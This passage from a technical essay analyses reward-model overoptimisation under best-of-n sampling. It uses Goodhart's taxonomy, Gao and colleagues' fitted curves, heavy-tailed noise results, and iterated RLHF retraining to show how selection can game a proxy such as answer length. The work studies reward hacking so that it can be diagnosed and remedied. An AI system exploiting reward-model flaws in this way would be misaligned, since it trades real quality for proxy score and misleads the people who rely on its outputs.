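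Checked correctness avoids this problem, and Frick and colleagues chose it partly because a response's style doesn't affect it. But it also can't measure any harm or benefit from style. A maths answer padded to three times its useful length is still correct, so best-of-n could select ever longer answers without any fall in measured accuracy. Some users may also prefer a program with a small bug and an explanation to a working program without one, but a correctness measure would treat choosing it as an error. Most of the evidence that reward models overrate length and formatting comes from open-ended writing, where correctness is not a useful measure.

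Small pools limit how large an n can be tested. With 32 responses per prompt, a fault that affects one response in 1,000 appears in about 3% of pools. In the padding example with 0.1% of responses padded, gold reward has dropped only from 0.97 to 0.94 by n = 32. An experiment of the audit's size would be unlikely to detect that drop, even though gold reward later falls below its starting level. The 59 combinations that passed the audit can therefore be considered safe only up to about n = 32.

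Averaging over prompts can also create a peak that no single prompt has. Suppose that selection quickly finds better answers on half of the prompts and slowly finds worse ones on the rest:

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first half | 50% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the second half | 50% | 46% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| Average | 50% | 58% | 62% | 58% | 51% |

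The average declines from n = 4 onwards, although accuracy only rises on one half and only falls on the other. The decline for Eurus-7B could be partly due to this kind of averaging, given how much its results differed between programs by Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku. Averages can also hide declines, as the rising overall curves of Yano and colleagues did. Separate curves for each language model and each level of difficulty would help with both problems, but each curve would be based on fewer prompts and have more sampling error.

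## Whether the fall is regressional, extremal or causal Goodhart

The usual names for this kind of failure come from Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a blog post that describes four ways in which a proxy can stop working once people optimise for it. Its main example is height as a proxy for skill at basketball:

- Regressional: choosing for the proxy also means choosing for "the difference between the proxy and the goal". A random seven-foot man in his twenties is probably a worse player than the best in the world, who is 6 feet 3.
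- Extremal: cases with an extreme proxy value may differ from the ordinary cases in which people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: if the proxy doesn't cause the goal, pushing the proxy up may leave the goal where it was. Practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims games the proxy, as when players lie about their height.

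Adversarial Goodhart matters little here. Gao and colleagues did not expect it in their 2022 experiment, because their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple formal models of the four kinds and splits the extremal kind in two. In "model insufficiency", a relationship learned from too few observations, or simplified on purpose, is roughly correct for ordinary cases but wrong for more extreme ones. In a "change in regime", the proxy follows one rule up to some value and another beyond it.

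Two earlier examples fit these descriptions closely. When quality is 2L − L², a scorer that rewards length alone includes the linear term but omits the squared term, which is model insufficiency. In the padding example, gold reward equals the score minus 1 at scores of 1 and 2, but the score minus 4 at a score of 3, which is a change in regime.

### Two meanings of "regressional"

Both texts define regressional Goodhart to cover any difference between proxy and goal, but they model only a proxy equal to the goal plus noise. Garrabrant doesn't specify the noise, while Manheim and Garrabrant assume it is normally distributed.

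Whether a decline is regressional depends on which of the two readings is used. If any difference between score and gold reward counts, every decline is regressional, because a response with a high score and a low gold reward has a large error by definition. This would include a decline caused by the 3-point bonus for padding. If only independent normal noise counts, no decline is regressional, because gold reward rises at every n under such noise.

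The advice in both texts assumes the narrow reading. Manheim and Garrabrant note that cases above a proxy threshold still have a higher average goal value than cases in general. Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four kinds, and recommends still choosing the option with the largest proxy value when nothing else is wrong. Anyone who calls a decline regressional in the broad sense and then follows that advice will keep raising n while the responses get worse.

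The benign case also may not belong under Goodhart's law at all. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the original post, objects that any definition of the law that includes this case is very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, and whether normally distributed noise causes one depends on which statistic is used. If gold reward and noise both have variance 1, the correlation between score and gold reward is 0.71 among all responses but only about 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%. Yet expected gold reward is half the score at every level, so a given increase in score predicts the same increase in gold reward at the top as anywhere else.

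### What α and β can identify

Gao and colleagues used the four labels to interpret their fitted curve, R(d) = d(α − βd). The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they took the gap between its slope and α, the initial slope of gold reward, as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They expected extremal Goodhart to account for most of β, the coefficient that bends the curve down. β was smaller for larger proxies, which they interpreted as greater robustness.

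In the worked example with normal noise, at n = 100, the proxy score divided by d is 1.87 and gold reward divided by d is 0.93, so the shortfall is 0.93. If the noise is replaced with a length bonus that has the same normal distribution and is independent of quality, both slopes stay exactly the same. The shortfall in α therefore measures how much of the selection goes into error, which can come from a consistent preference for long answers as easily as from noise.

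A positive β is also not enough to establish extremal Goodhart, because any mechanism that turns the calibration curve down can produce one over the range of n in an experiment. Such mechanisms include heavy-tailed noise and noise that varies more among bad responses. Gao and colleagues said they expected the cause to be extremal Goodhart, but they did not run a test that would distinguish it from these alternatives.

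Manheim and Garrabrant consider a proxy that depends on the goal and on another factor that its user has ignored. A reward model that favours length is a reasonable example. In their scheme, if the ignored factor has the same distribution as the error the user already expected, the result counts as worse regressional Goodhart. If its distribution is different, the result counts as model insufficiency, and if its effect is nonlinear, as a change in regime. The same bias towards length could therefore get any of the three labels, depending on the shape of the error.

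### Length as an extremal and as a causal example

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate extremal and causal Goodhart. The extremal example is the earlier one, in which length stops helping beyond the lengths in the training data. In the causal example, length itself never improves an answer, but the reward model learns to reward it because informative answers tend to be long.

Lengthening some answers and judging them again would distinguish causal from extremal Goodhart. Adding words helps up to a point if the fall is extremal, but never helps if it is causal, because length is then only a sign of informativeness.

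Best-of-n, however, selects among answers without lengthening them. Suppose that quality is informativeness, that length equals informativeness plus unrelated variation, that both parts are normally distributed with equal variance, and that the reward model scores length alone. Telling the language model to use more words would raise the score and leave quality unchanged. Picking the longest of 100 ordinary answers would still raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations, as in the example with normal noise, because longer answers are also more informative on average. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem goes away when one only samples cases with a high proxy value and doesn't intervene to produce them. By that test, the causal kind can't occur in best-of-n with a fixed language model. Gao and colleagues take a similar view, saying that causal Goodhart would look like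 the regressional kind in their experiments.

A mistaken causal assumption can still make selection useless. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a proxy and a goal that are related only through a shared cause, so they are uncorrelated once that cause is fixed. Best-of-n fixes the prompt. If long answers score well only because some prompts call for answers that are both long and good, length doesn't predict which of several answers to the same prompt is better, and the gold curve is flat. Manheim and Garrabrant say this case resembles extremal Goodhart.

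None of these versions of the length example makes gold reward fall. For that, the extra length has to do harm.

### The dispute over independent error

The theorems about heavy-tailed noise began in a blog post by Thomas and Kwa (2023), *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which classifies the problem as regressional Goodhart. The post still assumes that error is independent of value, but no longer that it is normally distributed. Gold reward can then rise and fall back to its starting level, where the option with the largest proxy value is no better than a random one, even in this supposedly benign kind of Goodhart.

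Thomas and Kwa call this outcome catastrophic. One reader objected that ending where one started is not very bad. The reply was that the word alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing an old skill while learning a new one. The objection is reasonable for best-of-n, because heavy-tailed independent noise wastes the extra samples but never makes the selected response worse on average than a random one.

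Other readers accepted the mathematics but doubted that it describes real failures. They thought error more likely depends on value, because a proxy that works in ordinary cases may be unrelated to the goal, or opposed to it, in unusual ones. The post itself acknowledges much of this, saying that complicated plans are likely to vary more in value and be harder to judge, which would make the size of the error depend on what is being judged. Kwa and colleagues later wrote that error and value do not seem to be independent in practice.

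A more basic objection is to treating a proxy as value plus error. Any two functions can be labelled the proxy and the goal, with the difference between them defined as the error. Maximising the proxy will then usually produce a large error, but only because of how the error was defined. The reply was that value and error can have a real meaning, because a reward model may miss some things that people value and reward some things that they don't.

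The objection is right that the subtraction explains nothing by itself. Whatever the source of the error, multiplying the proxy by Var(V)/Cov(S, V) makes the error uncorrelated with gold reward, provided that the covariance is positive. In the padding example this factor is about 1.21. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n still drives gold reward to −1. Writing S = V + X therefore doesn't imply any particular cause. Saying that X is independent of V is a substantive claim, and it needs evidence about the responses in question.

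In a discussion of the 2022 paper, another reader doubted that Goodhart effects separate as neatly as α and β suggest. Gao and colleagues replied that one part of regressional Goodhart does separate cleanly, the case where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus noise that meets the assumptions of their proof. They agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". Even that part is separable only in theory, because a length bonus can produce the same two slopes as noise.

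### What is extreme about best-of-n

Gao and colleagues describe extremal Goodhart as a failure that occurs when continued optimisation moves the responses outside the reward model's training data. That describes reinforcement learning better than best-of-n. Every response that best-of-n selects is an ordinary sample from the language model, and selection can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n. In the 2022 experiment, the reward model was also trained on comparisons between the language model's own responses. Even at n = 60,000, best-of-n moves the responses by only 10 nats. It would need about 10⁸⁷ samples to reach 200 nats, which reinforcement learning can reach.

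The training data can still cover the top of the ranking poorly, because so few responses fall there. At n = 1,000, the selected response usually comes from the top 0.1%. The proxies in the main 2022 experiments learned from 90,000 comparisons. The chance that both responses in a random pair come from the top 0.1% for their prompt is one in a million, so the expected number of such pairs in the training set is 0.09. For the top 1%, it is nine. A reward model also learns from other pairs, and what it learns may carry over to the top, but the training set contains almost no direct evidence about how to order the responses that best-of-1,000 chooses between. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's "model insufficiency", which includes having too few observations to find the true relationship.

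Garrabrant doesn't require unfamiliar cases either. The mathematical example of extremal Goodhart in the 2017 post is itself a case of best-of-n. Proxy and goal are correlated and jointly normal, except that no point can lie further than a fixed distance from the centre. One samples points and keeps the one with the largest proxy value. With a correlation of 0.8 and a limit of 3, the average value of the goal at each proxy value is:

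| Proxy value | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average goal | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 0 |

At first, taking more samples finds points that score high on both the proxy and the goal. Near the limit, points score so high on the proxy that they can't also score high on the goal. All of these points come from the same distribution, and more sampling only makes the extreme ones more likely to be selected.

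If "extremal" means that the relationship between score and quality is different at the top of the ranking, it applies to every decline in best-of-n, because gold reward can fall only if the calibration curve turns down somewhere. That includes declines caused by independent heavy-tailed noise, which Thomas and Kwa call regressional, so the term in this sense doesn't identify the cause.

### Whether fresh data would help

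The labels would matter in practice if they predicted which remedies work. Gao and colleagues made one such prediction, about collecting new comparisons on the latest responses and retraining the reward model. It concerns reinforcement learning, for which they fitted a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Suppose that training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round gives (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), the total is

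R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd·log k to the gold reward and leaves the α term unchanged. Under the paper's labels, this means it reduces extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The first assumption already contains half of the conclusion, because if α is constant, no round can reduce the regressional part. Reinforcement learning gives this assumption some support, since α barely changed with the size of the proxy there, but α did change in best-of-n. The second assumption fails when best-of-n is repeated with one scorer. Choosing the best of ten winners, each the best of ten, is the same as best-of-100, which has a distance of 1.90, whereas two rounds of 1.18 would add up to 2.37.

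*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining over four rounds of reinforcement learning, using a 410-million-parameter language model, small proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point, though it still declined slightly. Most methods gained little after the third round.

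Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, possibly because it used more data. But training it on only the newest comparisons, without increasing their number, also prevented the collapse. Fresh comparisons therefore helped even without a larger dataset, as the extremal explanation predicts.

The experiment doesn't test the formula. In those runs Wolf and colleagues restarted the language model from its original state in every round, so distances did not accumulate across rounds. When they continued from the previous round's model, as the formula assumes, the model failed to recover from an early decline, and average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. However, their rounds were long enough to go past the peak, while the formula is meant for short ones. They also did not estimate α, so the claim that the regressional part remains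 after retraining is untested.

For best-of-n, the padding example suggests why fresh comparisons could work. The reward model needs training comparisons in which a padded response loses to a good one. Only 0.6% of random pairs contain one of each, compared with 46% of pairs of best-of-100 winners, so people labelling the winners would produce about 80 times as many useful comparisons for the same effort.

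The same reasoning can apply to error that counts as regressional. The bias towards famous players in the Wimbledon example could count as independent noise, but a reward model could unlearn it from comparisons in which an obscure champion is preferred to a famous loser. Whether retraining helps depends on whether the new comparisons reveal a pattern in the error that the model can learn, which the regressional label doesn't determine.

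### Sorting by cause

Naming the kind of error avoids most of these ambiguities. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, also proposes sorting Goodhart problems by cause, though with different categories. For best-of-n, four kinds of error cover the cases in the literature:

| Kind of error | Gold reward as n grows | Goodhart labels that fit | Likely remedy |
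|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, thin-tailed noise | Rises or levels off if the noise is log-concave; otherwise a temporary fall is possible | Regressional | A more accurate reward model; more samples |
| Independent, heavy-tailed noise | Can rise, then returns to its starting level | Regressional for Thomas and Kwa; extremal by the shape of the curve | A limit on n; averaging delays the fall |
| Quality-dependent noise | Can rise, then fall below its starting level | Regressional in the broad sense; extremal by shape | A limit on n; better scoring of bad responses |
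| Systematic bias towards a feature | Can rise throughout, rise and fall, or fall from the start | Regressional or extremal, depending on the distribution | Comparisons that set the feature against quality |

A plot can help tell the first two rows apart. Gui and colleagues suggest taking responses known to be bad and plotting the logarithm of the share that score above each level. For noise similar to a normal distribution, the line keeps getting steeper. For Laplace noise it settles to a constant slope, and for heavy-tailed noise it flattens out. The method assumes that each score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and it needs enough bad responses to show the far tail.

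The last row, systematic bias, overlaps with the other three. Those three describe how score and quality vary together, which determines the gold curve, while systematic bias describes what in the text predicts the error. The same error can fit both descriptions, as with the polished wrong answers earlier. Yano and colleagues call a rise and fall "reward hacking" when wrong answers merely have more widely scattered scores, although their model doesn't include a cause for the scatter. The joint distribution of score and quality is enough to choose n, but repairing the reward model requires looking at the responses.
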